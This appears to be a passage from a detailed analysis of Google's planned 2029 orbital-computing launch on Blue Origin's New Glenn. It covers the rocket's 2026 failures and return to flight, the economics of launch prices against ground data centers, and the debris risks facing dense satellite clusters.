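The April failure was in the second stage. According to Aviation Week, the first burn ended as planned about 13 minutes after liftoff, and a second was due at 69 minutes. One of the engines then produced too little thrust. *Jeff Bezos’ Blue Origin grounds New Glenn rocket after a bad engine* (Dunn, 2026) reports that Blue Origin blamed the engine. AST SpaceMobile, which is building satellites that connect to ordinary phones, gave up on its BlueBird 7 satellite the same day, and it left orbit on 20 April.

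The restart that went wrong in April matters more to Google than the lost booster does, because Google's satellites will probably depend on the same kind of restart. A rocket usually reaches a 650 km orbit in two burns, one to climb and another, after a long coast, to make the orbit circular.

The FAA accepted Blue Origin's report on that failure within about six weeks, Gizmodo reports. Days later, the company was preparing its fourth rocket for launch.

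### The explosion of 28 May 2026

Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket exploded on the pad on 28 May during a hotfire, a prelaunch test in which the engines fire while clamps hold the rocket down. Nobody was hurt. The rocket was due to launch 48 satellites for Amazon's internet network, Leo (formerly Project Kuiper), as soon as 4 June.

Spaceflight Now's August article says the satellites were on top of the rocket when it exploded. This is probably a mistake, because Bloomberg Government's *Blue Origin’s New Glenn Rocket Explodes on Launchpad* (2026) reports that an Amazon spokesperson said none were aboard.

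LC-36A was Blue Origin's only working orbital launch pad. The explosion destroyed a lightning tower and the transporter-erector, the machine that carried the rocket to the pad and raised it upright. It also damaged the main support tower near its base, though crews could repair that in place. But in Blue Origin's *GS1-3 Hotfire Updates* (2026), chief executive Dave Limp reported that the propellant tanks, which take a very long time to replace, were in good shape. So were the twice-flown booster and three second stages stored nearby.

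In August, Limp traced the explosion to the main oxygen valve on one BE-4 engine. Engineers had confirmed the location from recovered hardware and had run more engine tests to understand the failure. The fix is a small change to the valve that Blue Origin can make on existing engines. Blue Origin is also modifying the BE-4 engines that United Launch Alliance uses on its Vulcan rocket.

That is encouraging, since a faulty valve is much easier to fix than a faulty engine design. But Limp did not say publicly why the valve failed. In his August update, he said the company was still working through its fault tree, a list of every possible cause that engineers rule out one at a time.

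Blue Origin decided not to rebuild the pad as it was. *New Glenn Return to Flight* (Limp, 2026) describes a method the company had already been developing for the 9x4. Workers join the two stages horizontally in a hangar and take them to the pad, where a crane lifts the rocket upright. The satellites go on last, so Blue Origin can run a hotfire before a customer's satellites are on the rocket. The method avoids waiting for a new transporter-erector, and Limp, the chief executive, expects it to allow more frequent launches. But the company has to learn a new procedure on its only pad, and strong winds can stop a crane.

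### The return to flight

On 1 June, four days after the explosion, Limp promised that New Glenn would fly again before the end of 2026. The date held up for months and then slipped:

- 29 October: the headline of SatNews' *Blue Origin Reconstructs Launch Complex 36 Tower, Targets November Return to Flight* (2026) still gives November. Bezos had said that month that he expected December.
- 4 November: Limp tells employees that the launch has moved to January 2027, because of delays in rebuilding the pad, including bad summer weather. The account comes from CNBC, by way of 凤凰网's *蓝色起源新格伦火箭因发射台重建延误复飞推迟至2027年1月* (2026).
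- 29 November: the date is now 22 January 2027 at the earliest, according to Galluccio (2026), in *New Glenn, ritorno al volo non prima del 22 gennaio 2027*.
- 4 December: press reports describe a hotfire of the second stage.

A person familiar with the plan told CNBC that the January date was only about ten days later than the previous target. If that target was in December, the new date would have been 10 January at the latest, so the launch has probably slipped a little more since.

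Even so, a launch on 22 January would come less than eight months after the explosion. When a Falcon 9 exploded on its Florida pad in September 2016, SpaceX took 15 months to launch from that pad again, though it had other pads and so less reason to hurry than Blue Origin. A slip of a few weeks in returning to flight is therefore a weak warning sign for 2029.

The second-stage hotfire is useful evidence because that stage caused the April failure. But a ground test cannot fully reproduce a restart after an hour of coasting in weightlessness. As of 5 December, there appears to be no newer milestone. Before it launches, Blue Origin will presumably repeat the full-rocket hotfire that went wrong in May.

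### The queue ahead of Google

New Glenn had a long list of customers before the explosion, and they have now lost most of a year. Some of their launches matter more to Blue Origin or the US government than a research flight does.

NASA's missions are the most urgent. Blue Origin now expects to launch its first Blue Moon cargo lander in the first quarter of 2027 instead of late summer 2026, with three more to follow. NASA also plans two crewed Moon landings in 2028, and Blue Origin is building one of the landers for that program. Scientific American warned that the explosion could derail the company's part in these missions. If New Glenn is short of launch slots in 2028, NASA has a strong claim on them.

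Amazon has the largest New Glenn booking, with 12 firm launches and 15 options. AST SpaceMobile wants New Glenn because the rocket can carry eight of the company's satellites at once, while a Falcon 9 carries three. On 25 November 2026, six days after the Google announcement, the satellite maker EnduroSat signed up for two dedicated launches. The Space Force planned in 2025 to assign Blue Origin seven national security missions. Blue Origin also listed the satellite operators Eutelsat, JSAT and Telesat as customers in 2022, though some may have made other arrangements since.

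Not all of these flights have to come before Google's. The table gives a rough range for how many might.

| Customer | Flights before Google's, low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 6 | 12 |
| NASA and Blue Moon | 3 | 7 |
| AST SpaceMobile | 1 | 3 |
| EnduroSat | 0 | 2 |
| National security and others | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 11 | 28 |

There are about 25 months between 22 January 2027 and the middle of the first quarter of 2029. To finish the launches on the list in that time, Blue Origin would have to fly New Glenn between 5 and 13 times a year. New Glenn made its first three flights in 15 months, a rate of 2.4 a year.

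SpaceX took longer than that to speed up its launches. Falcon 9 first flew in 2010 and made five flights in 2012 and 2013 combined, its third and fourth calendar years. For New Glenn, those years are 2027 and 2028. At that pace, New Glenn would not finish even the short version of the list by early 2029, and some customers would have to wait or leave.

Blue Origin has advantages that SpaceX lacked then. It already lands and reuses boosters, which SpaceX first did years later. It has also kept building rockets during the shutdown, and Limp says it is storing the stages, so it could have several ready when the pad reopens. In July 2026, NASA (2026) agreed to let the company test second stages at Stennis Space Center in Mississippi, although the stand there needs new equipment first. In October, Blue Origin announced investments meant to support several flights a week by the end of the decade,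 凤凰网 reports. That target is hard to believe for a rocket that has flown three times, but the company could fall far short of it and still have a launch available for Google.

Some customers are also moving to other rockets, which shortens the queue for New Glenn. Amazon has turned to United Launch Alliance and Arianespace while New Glenn is grounded, and AST SpaceMobile launched three satellites on a Falcon 9 in August.

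### Are two years enough?

New Glenn should be able to fly a single mission for Google in early 2029. The rocket already exists, and Blue Origin has found the faulty part and nearly finished the pad. Launch companies also don't serve customers strictly in order. If Google's satellites are ready in early 2029 and Amazon has a dozen similar flights left, Blue Origin could delay one of Amazon's by a month without much harm.

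An early 2029 launch depends on several steps going right in sequence. New Glenn has to return to flight without another serious failure, then fly at least twice as often as before. Blue Origin also has to prepare its first near-polar launch, probably with the landing ship in a new place. Until it finishes LC-36B or builds a pad at Vandenberg, damage to one pad can stop all New Glenn launches, as it did in May.

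Another grounding is a real possibility. If New Glenn makes six flights in the year before Google's, and each has a 5% chance of a failure that grounds the rocket, the chance of at least one grounding that year is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. With a 10% chance per flight, it is 47%. Both assumed rates are lower than New Glenn's record so far, which is one failure in three flights. SpaceX's failures in 2015 and 2016 grounded Falcon 9 for about six months and four and a half months, and a similar gap in late 2028 would almost certainly make Google miss its target quarter.

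Blue Origin also keeps changing the rocket. It is raising the thrust of both engine types. Blue Origin's *Returning Launch Complex 36 to Two Pads* appeared in November 2026 alongside news of a third stage and a new booster engine called Northstar. The third stage is for higher orbits than Google needs, but engine changes could reach the 7x2 before 2029, and each could introduce a new fault.

The satellites could also easily be late. Google has had one small prototype in orbit since October 2026, but the pair that will test laser links is not due until 2027. Overall, a fair guess might be a one-in-four chance of a launch by the end of March 2029 and somewhat better than even odds by the end of that year. These estimates should change a good deal once New Glenn has flown a few times in 2027.

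## How cheap must launch become for computing in orbit to pay?

Launch prices probably have to fall to between $50 and $200 per kilogram before large orbital data centers can compete with those on the ground. Most estimates of today's price are between $1,500 and $3,600. Google's researchers think $200 is possible by about 2035, but the satellites also have to become much cheaper. The 2029 flight will almost certainly cost many times more than the ground electricity it replaces, so it makes sense only as research.

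### The launched power price

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues compare orbit with the ground using what they call the launched power price. This is the cost of launching one kilowatt of satellite power, divided by the satellite's years of life:

launched power price = launch price per kg × satellite mass ÷ (power × years of life)

Their main example is the Starlink v2 mini, an internet satellite that SpaceX builds in large numbers. It weighs 575 kg and lasts about five years. SpaceX doesn't publish its power, so the team estimated it from the area of its solar panels, about 105 square meters, with the same assumptions about cells and sunlight as in the cooling section:

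105 × 1.361 × 0.22 × 0.90 = about 28 kilowatts

At $3,600 per kilogram, the team's figure for a reusable Falcon 9, the launched power price is about $14,700 per kilowatt per year. At $200 per kilogram, it is about $810. The team made the same calculation for three other satellites:

| Satellite | Mass | Power | Years of life | Mass per kilowatt | Price per kW per year at $3,600/kg | At $200/kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
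| Starlink v2 mini | 575 kg | 28 kW | 5 | 21 kg | $14,700 | $810 |
| Starlink v1 | 260 kg | 7 kW | 5 | 37 kg | $26,600 | $1,470 |
| OneWeb | 150 kg | 0.8 kW | 5 | 188 kg | $135,800 | $7,500 |
| Iridium | 860 kg | 2 kW | 12.5 | 430 kg | $124,600 | $6,900 |

To estimate the cost of power on the ground, the team uses US electricity prices of 6 to 25 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center must buy 1.09 to 1.4 kilowatt-hours for every one that reaches the computers, mostly because of cooling. Supplying the computers with one kilowatt for a year therefore costs $570 to $3,000.

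At $200 per kilogram, launching a Starlink-like satellite would cost about as much as buying electricity on the ground. The break-even launch price ranges from about $140 per kilogram, compared with the cheapest US power, to about $730, compared with the most expensive. The team chose $200 partly because SpaceX and others often cite it as the point where launch may stop being the limiting cost.

The satellite's mass per kilowatt matters as much as the launch price. OneWeb and Iridium satellites are heavy for their power because they were built for communication, which needs little of it. A computing satellite should be closer to Starlink, but it also needs large radiators and a heavy computer. Turyshev estimates 34 to 59 kg per kilowatt of computing, which would cost $1,360 to $2,360 per kilowatt per year to launch at Google's target price. The integrated panels that Gaalema and colleagues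 propose would need only about 9 kg per kilowatt, or $360 a year, if someone can develop all the custom parts.

The formula also assumes that the satellite uses all its power all the time. Heat and limited energy prevented this on BUPT-1, a satellite that Li and colleagues studied. If a satellite can run its chips only half the time, each kilowatt it actually uses costs twice as much.

### What does a New Glenn launch cost?

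Google and Blue Origin have not disclosed the price of the 2029 launch, and Blue Origin does not appear to publish a price list. Public estimates for a New Glenn launch range from about $68 million to $110 million, and neither figure seems to come from Blue Origin.

Known government contracts fall well outside that range. NASA paid about $20 million to send its two ESCAPADE probes to Mars on New Glenn's second flight, a low price for a customer willing to risk a new rocket. Under the Space Force's 2025 plan, Blue Origin's seven national security missions would cost about $2.4 billion, or $340 million each, but these missions have extra engineering and security requirements. The public estimates are plausible for a commercial customer, but Google's price could easily fall outside them.

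If New Glenn flew with its full 45 tons, they would give:

$68 million to $110 million ÷ 45,000 kg = about $1,500 to $2,400 per kilogram

For Starlink-like satellites, launch would cost roughly $6,200 to $10,000 per kilowatt per year, several times the price of ground power. The actual flight will probably cost much more per kilogram than this estimate assumes. New Glenn can lift less to near-polar orbits, perhaps 25 to 30 tons, and folded panels and radiators may fill the fairing before they reach that weight. On a dedicated launch, the customer also pays for unused capacity.

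The next table applies the same launch prices to the illustrative satellites from the section on New Glenn.

| Payload | Launch price per kg | Price per kW per year |
|---|---|---|
| 45 tons of Starlink-like satellites in an easterly orbit | $1,500 to $2,400 | $6,200 to $10,000 |
| Five 100-kilowatt satellites, 20 tons in total | $3,400 to $5,500 | $27,000 to $44,000 |
| Ten 35-kilowatt satellites, 16 tons in total | $4,300 to $6,900 | $39,000 to $63,000 |

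Five 100-kilowatt satellites would use 500 kilowatts. On the ground, that much electricity would cost between $1.4 million and $7.5 million over five years. The launch alone would cost at least nine times as much.

### Can launch prices fall to $200 by 2035?

Google's forecast depends on a learning rate, the percentage by which a price falls each time cumulative output doubles. SpaceX's price was at least $30,000 per kilogram, adjusted for inflation, when it introduced its small Falcon 1 rocket. By the time it introduced the much larger Falcon Heavy, it had launched about 400 tons in total and the price was about $1,800. From this history, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate a learning rate of about 20%. They then extend the trend to $200:

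ln(200 ÷ 1,800) ÷ ln(0.8) = 9.85 doublings

400 tons × 2^9.85 = about 370,000 tons

SpaceX's Starship is the only rocket now flying that could plausibly launch that much. At 200 tons per flight, it would need about 1,800 flights, or 180 a year for ten years. A trend like this can last, since the price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative production for more than 40 years.

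Starship is flying about four times a year. NextLiftoff's *Starship launch schedule* lists three flights in 2026 before Flight 15, which followed in November. All of them were still part of the rocket's development:

- On Flight 12, in May, one of the booster's 33 engines shut down early and others failed to run properly on the way back, Spaceflight Now reports.
- Flight 14, in September, was to be the first attempt to reach orbit, with 26 Starlink satellites aboard, according to Kite (2026), in *SpaceX preps Starship Flight 14 for historic first orbital test launch Monday*.
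- On Flight 15, SpaceX sent the upper stage on a 22-hour test but called off its plan to catch the booster with the launch tower's arms (*SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test*).

If the number of Starship flights doubled every year from now on, the total would pass 1,800 in 2034, when SpaceX would be launching nearly three a day. Falcon 9 launches grew more slowly, from about 25 in 2020 to 165 in 2025, doubling roughly every two years. At that pace, Starship would make about 350 flights by the end of 2035.

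Current approvals from the Federal Aviation Administration also limit Starship to 145 launches a year, according to *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) by Forethought. Forethought, a research organization that works on the effects of advanced AI, thinks regulators are more likely than not to raise the limit if demand grows.

Flying less often would raise the forecast price less than proportionally, because the price depends on how many times the total mass launched doubles. With 350 flights of 200 tons each, the formula gives about $340 per kilogram. Google's team calculates that launching 104,000 tons, less than a third of the original target, would bring the price to about $300.

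The learning rate matters more. The team gets rates between 18% and 24%, depending on the starting point and price data. Reaching $200 would take about 860,000 tons at 18% but only about 100,000 tons at 24%.

The most serious problem is that customers' prices seem to have stopped following the learning curve. By Forethought's count, SpaceX launched about 2,500 Starlink satellites in 2025, which at 575 kg each comes to more than 1,400 tons. The total mass the company has launched has therefore doubled at least three times since it reached 400 tons, and a 20% learning rate implies a price below about $920 per kilogram today. Most published figures are much higher. The main exception comes from Bain & Company, one of two consultancies that have modeled orbital data centers (the other is BCG).

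| Source | Current launch price or cost per kg | What it probably measures |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and colleagues | $3,600 | Price of a reusable Falcon 9 |
| Turyshev | About $3,400 | Public price of a dedicated Falcon 9 |
| Forethought and BCG | About $1,500 | Close to the list price of a full Falcon Heavy |
| Bain & Company | About $600 | Falcon 9, perhaps SpaceX's own cost |

The last column is partly guesswork, because Forethought, BCG and Bain don't explain their figures in detail. According to a European Parliament briefing (EPRS, 2026), reusable rockets have brought launch costs down to several thousand euros per kilogram, and the European Space Agency is aiming for €280 with a new super-heavy rocket.

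The likely explanation is that SpaceX's costs have fallen but its prices have not, since it has little competition. Google's team cites estimates that SpaceX keeps up to 75% of the launch price as profit. The researchers say they are assessing what the underlying economics could support, not predicting the actual price. That is a reasonable way to judge whether orbital computing could ever work. But Google doesn't own a rocket company, so the economics of its own satellites depend on the price it is charged.

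The team also estimated launch costs by adding up the expected cost of building, fueling and refurbishing a future version of Starship. This gives about $460 per kilogram if SpaceX throws everything away after one flight, $60 or less if each part flies ten times, and $15 or less if each flies 100 times. Reuse can't lower the cost below about $8, which is the cost of fuel. Forethought's estimate is similar without reuse, at $475, but higher with it, at $93 for ten flights and $51 for 25.

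At a 75% profit margin, a cost of $60 means a price of $240, and Forethought's $93 means $372. To charge $200 at that margin, SpaceX would have to cut its cost to $50, which Forethought estimates would take about 25 flights per vehicle. Boosters for the smaller Falcon 9 have flown more than 30 times, but SpaceX does not appear to have flown any Starship upper stage twice. Forethought points to the heat shield as a recurring obstacle.

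The forecast is also partly circular, because cheap launch may depend on orbital data centers that nobody will build until launch is cheap. Google's team thinks the tonnage is unlikely to grow fast enough without large new constellations from companies other than SpaceX, and suggests that AI computing could provide that demand. Even if all 370,000 tons were orbital data centers, they would provide only about nine gigawatts at 40 kg per kilowatt. Turyshev cites projections that US data centers' average power use will grow by 17 to 46 gigawatts between 2023 and 2028.

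A price of $200 by 2035 is possible but optimistic. About $300 to $500 looks more likely if Starship succeeds and grows about as fast as Falcon 9 did.

### What does the $200 threshold leave out?

The $810 launched power price covers only transport, not the cost of building the satellite's solar panels. An electricity bill on the ground includes the cost of the power station too. Google's team says its comparison is not a full economic analysis.

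The cost of solar panels alone could cancel the savings from cheaper launch. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that panels like those on the newest Starlink satellites cost $10 to $30 per watt today, or $2,000 to $6,000 per kilowatt per year over five years. At those prices, power in orbit would barely compete with expensive ground power even if launch were free. The researchers expect the price to fall to between $5 and $20 per watt.

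The table adds some of the missing costs to Google's $200 case, one at a time. It uses the lower future price for panels and 40 kg per kilowatt, which is within Turyshev's range.

| What the figure includes, at $200 per kg | Cost per kW per year |
|---|---|
| Launch of a Starlink-like satellite | $810 |
| Launch of a computing satellite at 40 kg per kilowatt | $1,600 |
| The same, with its solar panels | $2,600 to $5,600 |
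| The same, if 10% of the satellites fail each year | $3,300 to $7,100 |

The estimate for the ground must also include a data center's building, cooling equipment and grid connection, which Turyshev puts at $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. Spreading that over 20 years and adding electricity brings the total to about $1,100 to $5,000 per kilowatt per year. This range overlaps with the one for orbit, so computing in orbit could cost less than at an expensive site on the ground, but not less than at a typical one unless the satellites are cheap and reliable.

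The table still leaves out several costs of computing in orbit:

- **Other satellite parts.** The radiators, thrusters, structure and control systems all cost money to build and test, and so do the spare chips that replace repairs.
- **Aging chips.** On the ground, a company can put new chips in an old building and keep using its power and cooling. In orbit, it has to replace the whole satellite. If a satellite's computing loses 20% of its value each year as better chips appear, and 10% of the satellites also fail each year, Turyshev calculates that the cost of useful computing nearly doubles over five years.
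- **Insurance.** Premiums are usually a percentage of the value of the satellites and launch, and insurers charge more for a rocket with a recent failure. Google could afford to carry the risk itself, but it would then have to count the possible loss as a cost.
- **Ground links.** A ground station for laser links costs roughly $5 million to $50 million, by Turyshev's estimate. For a 500-kilowatt fleet, even the cheapest would add $10,000 per kilowatt. A large fleet could spread the cost, and a pilot could use radio instead.

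Turyshev calculates that at 40 kg per kilowatt, launching and building a satellite must together cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to match the price of ground infrastructure. Today's Falcon 9 launch price alone is 3.4 to 13.5 times that.

This limit leaves out the ground data center's electricity bill, which makes it too low. It also counts the full cost of a building that can last 20 years against a satellite that lasts about five, which makes it too high. Counting five years of electricity and a quarter of the building's cost gives a limit of about $130 to $630 per kilogram. If launch costs $200 per kilogram, a company competing with a cheap ground site has no money left to build the satellite.

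### Why do the cost studies disagree?

Forethought makes the most favorable detailed case for computing in orbit. It compares ways to provide one gigawatt of computing for five years, with $25.6 billion of chips in every scenario. A data center connected to the grid costs $37.6 billion. An orbital one costs $48.2 billion if launch is $250 per kilogram, $35.0 billion at $100 and $30.3 billion at $50. The $100 and $50 scenarios also assume lighter hardware.

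BCG is more skeptical. It estimates that computing in orbit costs 2.5 to 3 times as much as on the ground today, and would cost about 1.5 times as much after a decade of realistic progress. Even if Starship meets its goals and few satellites fail, orbit would cost 10% to 20% more. Bain estimates that orbit costs only about 50% more today, and thinks it could become cheaper than the ground by the mid-2030s if launch prices fall to between $50 and $100 per kilogram.

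An online calculator by Andrew McCalip, an engineer at the space startup Varda, puts a one-gigawatt data center on the ground at $15.9 billion over five years, according to *Crunching the numbers*, and an orbital one at $51.1 billion, more than three times as much, according to 3DTested. But $15.9 billion is too little to include the chips at Forethought's price. Adding $25.6 billion for chips to both totals would lower the ratio to about 1.8.

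| Study | Launch price per kg | Cost of orbit relative to the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Bain & Company, today | $600 | About 1.5 |
| BCG, today | $1,500 | 2.5 to 3 |
| BCG, in five to ten years | About $500 | 1.5 to 1.8 |
| BCG, best case | Perhaps $100 | 1.1 to 1.2 |
| Forethought | $250 | 1.3 |
| Forethought | $100 | 0.9 |
| Forethought | $50 | 0.8 |

*Deep Tech to Space*, a study the European Space Agency helped fund, concludes that orbital data centers are technically feasible today but not yet competitive on cost. For the European Space Policy Institute's *Data Centres in Space* (2025), engineers at the Technical University of Munich modeled two one-gigawatt designs and identified the main economic barriers.

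Much of the disagreement about today's costs comes from the launch price. Bain's and BCG's figures both imply satellites that weigh a little over 20 kg per kilowatt. Bain assumes a launch price of $600 per kilogram, or about $14,000 per kilowatt, while BCG assumes $1,500 per kilogram, or $30,000 per kilowatt. Bain's price may be right for SpaceX, which can launch its own satellites at cost, but it is probably far too low for Google.

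Forecasts for the 2030s differ mainly over hardware costs. At $100 per kilogram, launching a satellite that weighs 40 kg per kilowatt costs $4,000 per kilowatt, much less than the chips. After launch costs, Forethought's $100 scenario leaves only about $5,000 to $6,000 per kilowatt for the panels, radiators and everything else apart from the chips. Gaalema and colleagues put the future price of the panels alone at $5,000 to $20,000 per kilowatt. Forethought's result therefore depends on very cheap satellites, which nobody has yet built, though mass production might make them possible.

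BCG is much more pessimistic about chips than Forethought and Bain, which assume that chips cost the same in orbit as on the ground. BCG estimates that orbital computing costs $660 million to $750 million per megawatt over 20 years, about half of it for graphics processors. That half is more than BCG's total for a ground data center, which is $230 million to $300 million, so BCG must be assuming that chips cost more in orbit or wear out faster there.

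Failures make the difference larger. Forethought assumes that 9% of the computing capacity fails each year. It counts the wasted panels and cooling as a cost of orbit, but not the failed chips, since a ground operator would have to replace those too. BCG assumes that a failure can mean retiring a whole satellite. In its five-to-ten-year scenario, orbit costs 1.5 times as much as the ground at a 10% failure rate and 1.8 times as much at 30%.

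Supporters of orbital computing also argue that the cheapest option on the ground may not be available. In many parts of the US, a new data center can wait up to five years for a grid connection, and Forethought cites an estimate that local opposition had blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects by mid-2025. A company that can't get power might pay extra to compute in orbit.

Companies on the ground can build their own power supply, so computing in orbit would have to beat off-grid sites as well as grid-connected ones. Forethought notes that xAI opened its Memphis data center in 122 days with gas generators on site. In Forethought's comparison, a site with its own solar panels and gas backup costs $36.8 billion, slightly less than the grid-connected one.

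BCG thinks some customers will pay a premium anyway, such as governments that don't want sensitive data to pass through other countries. It expects orbital data centers to win 10% to 15% of the AI data center market by 2040, mostly for work that can wait. That seems high for a service BCG expects to cost more, since most such work could also be done in a cheap data center on the ground.

### Why buy a launch so early?

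In 2025, Google gave two reasons for starting Project Suncatcher before it is economical, though these were for the project as a whole, not this launch. One is the project's long lead time. The other is research, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say future experiments in space should address cooling, fast communication with the ground, and reliability and repair.

Both reasons are convincing. If the satellites launch in 2029 and last five years, Google will know how they age by 2034, about when it expects launch to become affordable. Waiting until 2035 to start the same test would delay the results until 2040. Flying whole racks can also provide evidence that small prototypes can't about satellite costs and failure rates, which the cost studies disagree about most.

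The remaining reasons are inference:

- **A place in the queue.** Given New Glenn's backlog, a company that waits until its satellites are finished may have to wait again for a rocket, so booking about two years ahead is sensible.
- **A small price for Google.** Its parent company, Alphabet, spent about $90 billion on capital projects in 2025. A $110 million launch is less than half a day of spending at that rate.
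- **Avoiding a much larger mistake.** In Forethought's model, the $250 and $100 scenarios differ by $13 billion per gigawatt. If the flight had just a 1% chance of preventing an error that size, it would be worth $130 million, more than the highest public estimate of the launch price.

The case for waiting is that launching the same 20 tons later, at $200 per kilogram, would cost $4 million instead of $68 million to $110 million. By 2035 Google will also be using different chips and probably lighter satellites, so some of what it learns from the 2029 flight will be out of date. Results about failed chips may not apply to new designs, though results about pumps, radiators and solar panels should stay useful longer.

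## What dangers would the satellites add in orbit and in the atmosphere?

The satellites Google plans to launch in 2029 would add very little danger, because there will be only a few of them. By a rough estimate, five such satellites would together take one or two hits in five years from debris at least a centimeter wide, most likely on a solar panel. The 81-satellite cluster in Google's 2025 paper would take about 27 hits over the same period, and if one satellite broke up, it would probably damage its neighbors. Satellites also leave metal particles when they burn up, which could harm the ozone layer, but nobody knows yet by how much.

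### Why sun-synchronous orbits are crowded

Imaging and weather satellites need the same lighting on every pass, so operators have been filling sun-synchronous orbits for decades. At a given altitude, these orbits all have nearly the same inclination, about 98° at 650 km, so their planes cross near the poles and satellites from every plane pass through the same narrow band of latitude. *An Orbital House of Cards* (2025), a study of close approaches, notes that objects can be especially dense near the highest latitudes their orbits reach.

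According to the European Space Agency (ESA, 2026), operators of satellites between 400 and 600 km mainly need to coordinate large numbers of working satellites. Higher up, the bigger problem is debris that stays in orbit for a long time. ESA's categories of objects that pass close to satellites include fragments of Fengyun-1C, which China destroyed in a 2007 missile test, and of Iridium 33 and Cosmos-2251, which collided in 2009. Both events happened above 750 km, and their debris passes through 650 km as it sinks.

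ESA (2025) estimates that more than 50,000 debris objects are larger than 10 cm and more than 1.2 million are larger than 1 cm. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) estimates that low Earth orbit alone contains more than a million pieces between 1 and 10 cm. If a million pieces were spread evenly through that region, about 25,000 would be at altitudes between 625 and 675 km. That figure could easily be too high or too low by a factor of two or three.

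A sun-synchronous satellite meets debris in equatorial orbits at about 10 km per second. At that speed, a solid aluminum ball 1 cm wide has as much energy as a small car at 40 km per hour. Two dawn-dusk satellites would meet even faster, at nearly 15 km per second, if they circled the day-night line in opposite directions, one going north at dawn and the other at dusk.

### How often would debris hit?

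The expected number of hits depends on how much debris there is, how fast it arrives and how much area it can strike:

hits per year = pieces per cubic km × relative speed × exposed area × seconds in a year

With a million pieces spread evenly and a relative speed of 10 km per second, this gives about 0.00025 hits per square meter per year. The table uses that rate for the 100-kilowatt example satellite from earlier sections, which weighs about four tons. It includes only half of the satellite's 370 square meters of solar panel, because the panels fly roughly edge-on.

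| Expected hits by centimeter-size debris in five years | Five satellites | 81 satellites |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 1.2 | 19 |
| Radiators | 0.5 | 8 |
| Body with the computer | 0.03 | 0.5 |

If a satellite pumps coolant through its radiator, a hole there can be much worse than a hole in a solar panel, which usually reduces power only a little. In December 2022, a Soyuz capsule docked at the International Space Station lost its coolant through a hole less than a millimeter wide, which Russian officials blamed on a meteoroid. Millimeter-size debris is roughly a hundred times as common as centimeter-size debris, so the radiators would need armor over their pipes, or many separate heat pipes.

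Keeping the radiators edge-on to both the Sun and the ground makes this harder, because they then face straight ahead, toward most of the oncoming debris.

Debris larger than 10 cm is much rarer. Based on ESA's totals, there is about a 7% chance that a piece this large would hit any part of the five satellites in five years if they never dodged. Under the same conditions, the 81-satellite cluster would be hit about once on average.

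### Could one collision spread through a cluster?

The best-known warning about Suncatcher and debris is *Google's plan to put data centers in the sky*, a 2025 article in The Conversation by Mojtaba Akhavan-Tafti, a space scientist at the University of Michigan. Akhavan-Tafti argues that satellites less than 200 meters apart have no margin for error. One impact could destroy a satellite and throw it into its neighbors, which could wipe out the whole cluster and scatter millions of pieces of debris.

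The first step of this argument is sound. NASA's standard breakup model predicts that a four-ton satellite that shatters completely produces about 130,000 pieces larger than 1 cm, including 2,600 larger than 10 cm. If the pieces flew off evenly in all directions, a neighbor 150 meters away with 100 square meters facing the breakup would be hit by about 46 pieces larger than 1 cm, including about one larger than 10 cm.

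Total destruction of the cluster is much less likely. Fragments usually leave a breakup at around 100 meters per second, a hundredth of the speed of the original impact, so a one-gram piece would hit a neighboring satellite about as hard as an airgun pellet. Engineers commonly assume that a satellite shatters only if an impact delivers more than 40 joules per gram of satellite, or 160 million joules for a four-ton satellite. A one-kilogram fragment at 100 meters per second carries 5,000 joules. The neighbors might well lose power or cooling, but they would probably stay in one piece.

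Akhavan-Tafti also estimates that the cluster would encounter debris larger than a grain of sand every five seconds. That is about two grains per square meter per year over a disc 1 km in radius, so the figure probably includes all debris that passes through the cluster, whether or not it hits a satellite. Each satellite's solar panels would still take hundreds of small hits a year. The Hubble Space Telescope's old panels came back to Earth with thousands of tiny craters.

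A dead satellite within the cluster may be a more likely danger than a strike from outside. Neighboring satellites would move past each other at only about 20 centimeters per second, although Akhavan-Tafti compares the cluster to 81 cars racing at 17,500 miles per hour. If one satellite lost control and drifted into another, the collision would be slow, but it could still tangle or snap their panels and leave both drifting.

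### What spacing and passive safety can do

Google does not appear to have replied publicly to Akhavan-Tafti. In January, SatNews (2026) ran the headline "Google Addresses Orbital Debris Risks for Project Suncatcher AI Constellation", but the article quotes nothing from Google about debris. The 2025 paper includes a flight-control model meant to keep the satellites close together without collisions, but it doesn't describe how the satellites would detect debris.

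Formation-flight specialists Pénot and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Designing Dense Satellite Clusters for Distributed Space-based Datacenters*, kept Google's minimum distance of 100 meters but fitted 367 satellites into the same 1 km radius, more than four times as many as Google. They tilted the cluster so that each satellite follows a circle around the center instead of an ellipse, and the whole pattern turns like a wheel. Their safety rule covers only the distance between the cluster's own satellites, not the risk from debris, which would have more satellites to hit in the same space.

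Flying this close is still unusual. In September 2026, *2 private spacecraft zoom within 650 feet of each other* (Wall, 2026) described a pass at about 200 meters, involving only two spacecraft, as an impressive feat.

Passive safety means choosing orbits in which a satellite that loses its thrusters still misses the others. Small errors make a dead satellite drift mainly forward or backward along its orbit. In Google's flat cluster, two satellites are at the same height twice per orbit, and only their distance along the orbit separates them, so they can collide if one drifts. The wheel-like design has the same weakness.

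The remedy is to make each satellite also swing from side to side, with the sideways gap widest when the height difference is zero. A drifting satellite then passes around its neighbor. Germany's TanDEM-X pair flew this way. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues mention sideways motion as an option for passive safety, but their example cluster does not use it.

### Can the satellites dodge debris?

Satellites already routinely avoid large debris. The US Space Force tracks more than 40,000 objects larger than a softball and warns operators about close approaches. Starlink satellites made 144,404 avoidance maneuvers in the first half of 2025, according to Akhavan-Tafti, a rate of nearly 40 a year for each of about 7,500 satellites.

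At the same rate, five satellites would make about 200 maneuvers a year, and 81 would make about 3,100. Google would probably need fewer, because SpaceX moves its satellites to avoid much smaller collision risks than many operators act on.

The maneuvers take little fuel. If a satellite speeds up by just 1 centimeter per second, 12 hours later it will be about 1.3 km from where it would otherwise have been. But in a tight cluster, a satellite that did this alone would drift past its neighbors, so all 81 would have to make the same change together. This is why Akhavan-Tafti compares the cluster to a flock of birds.

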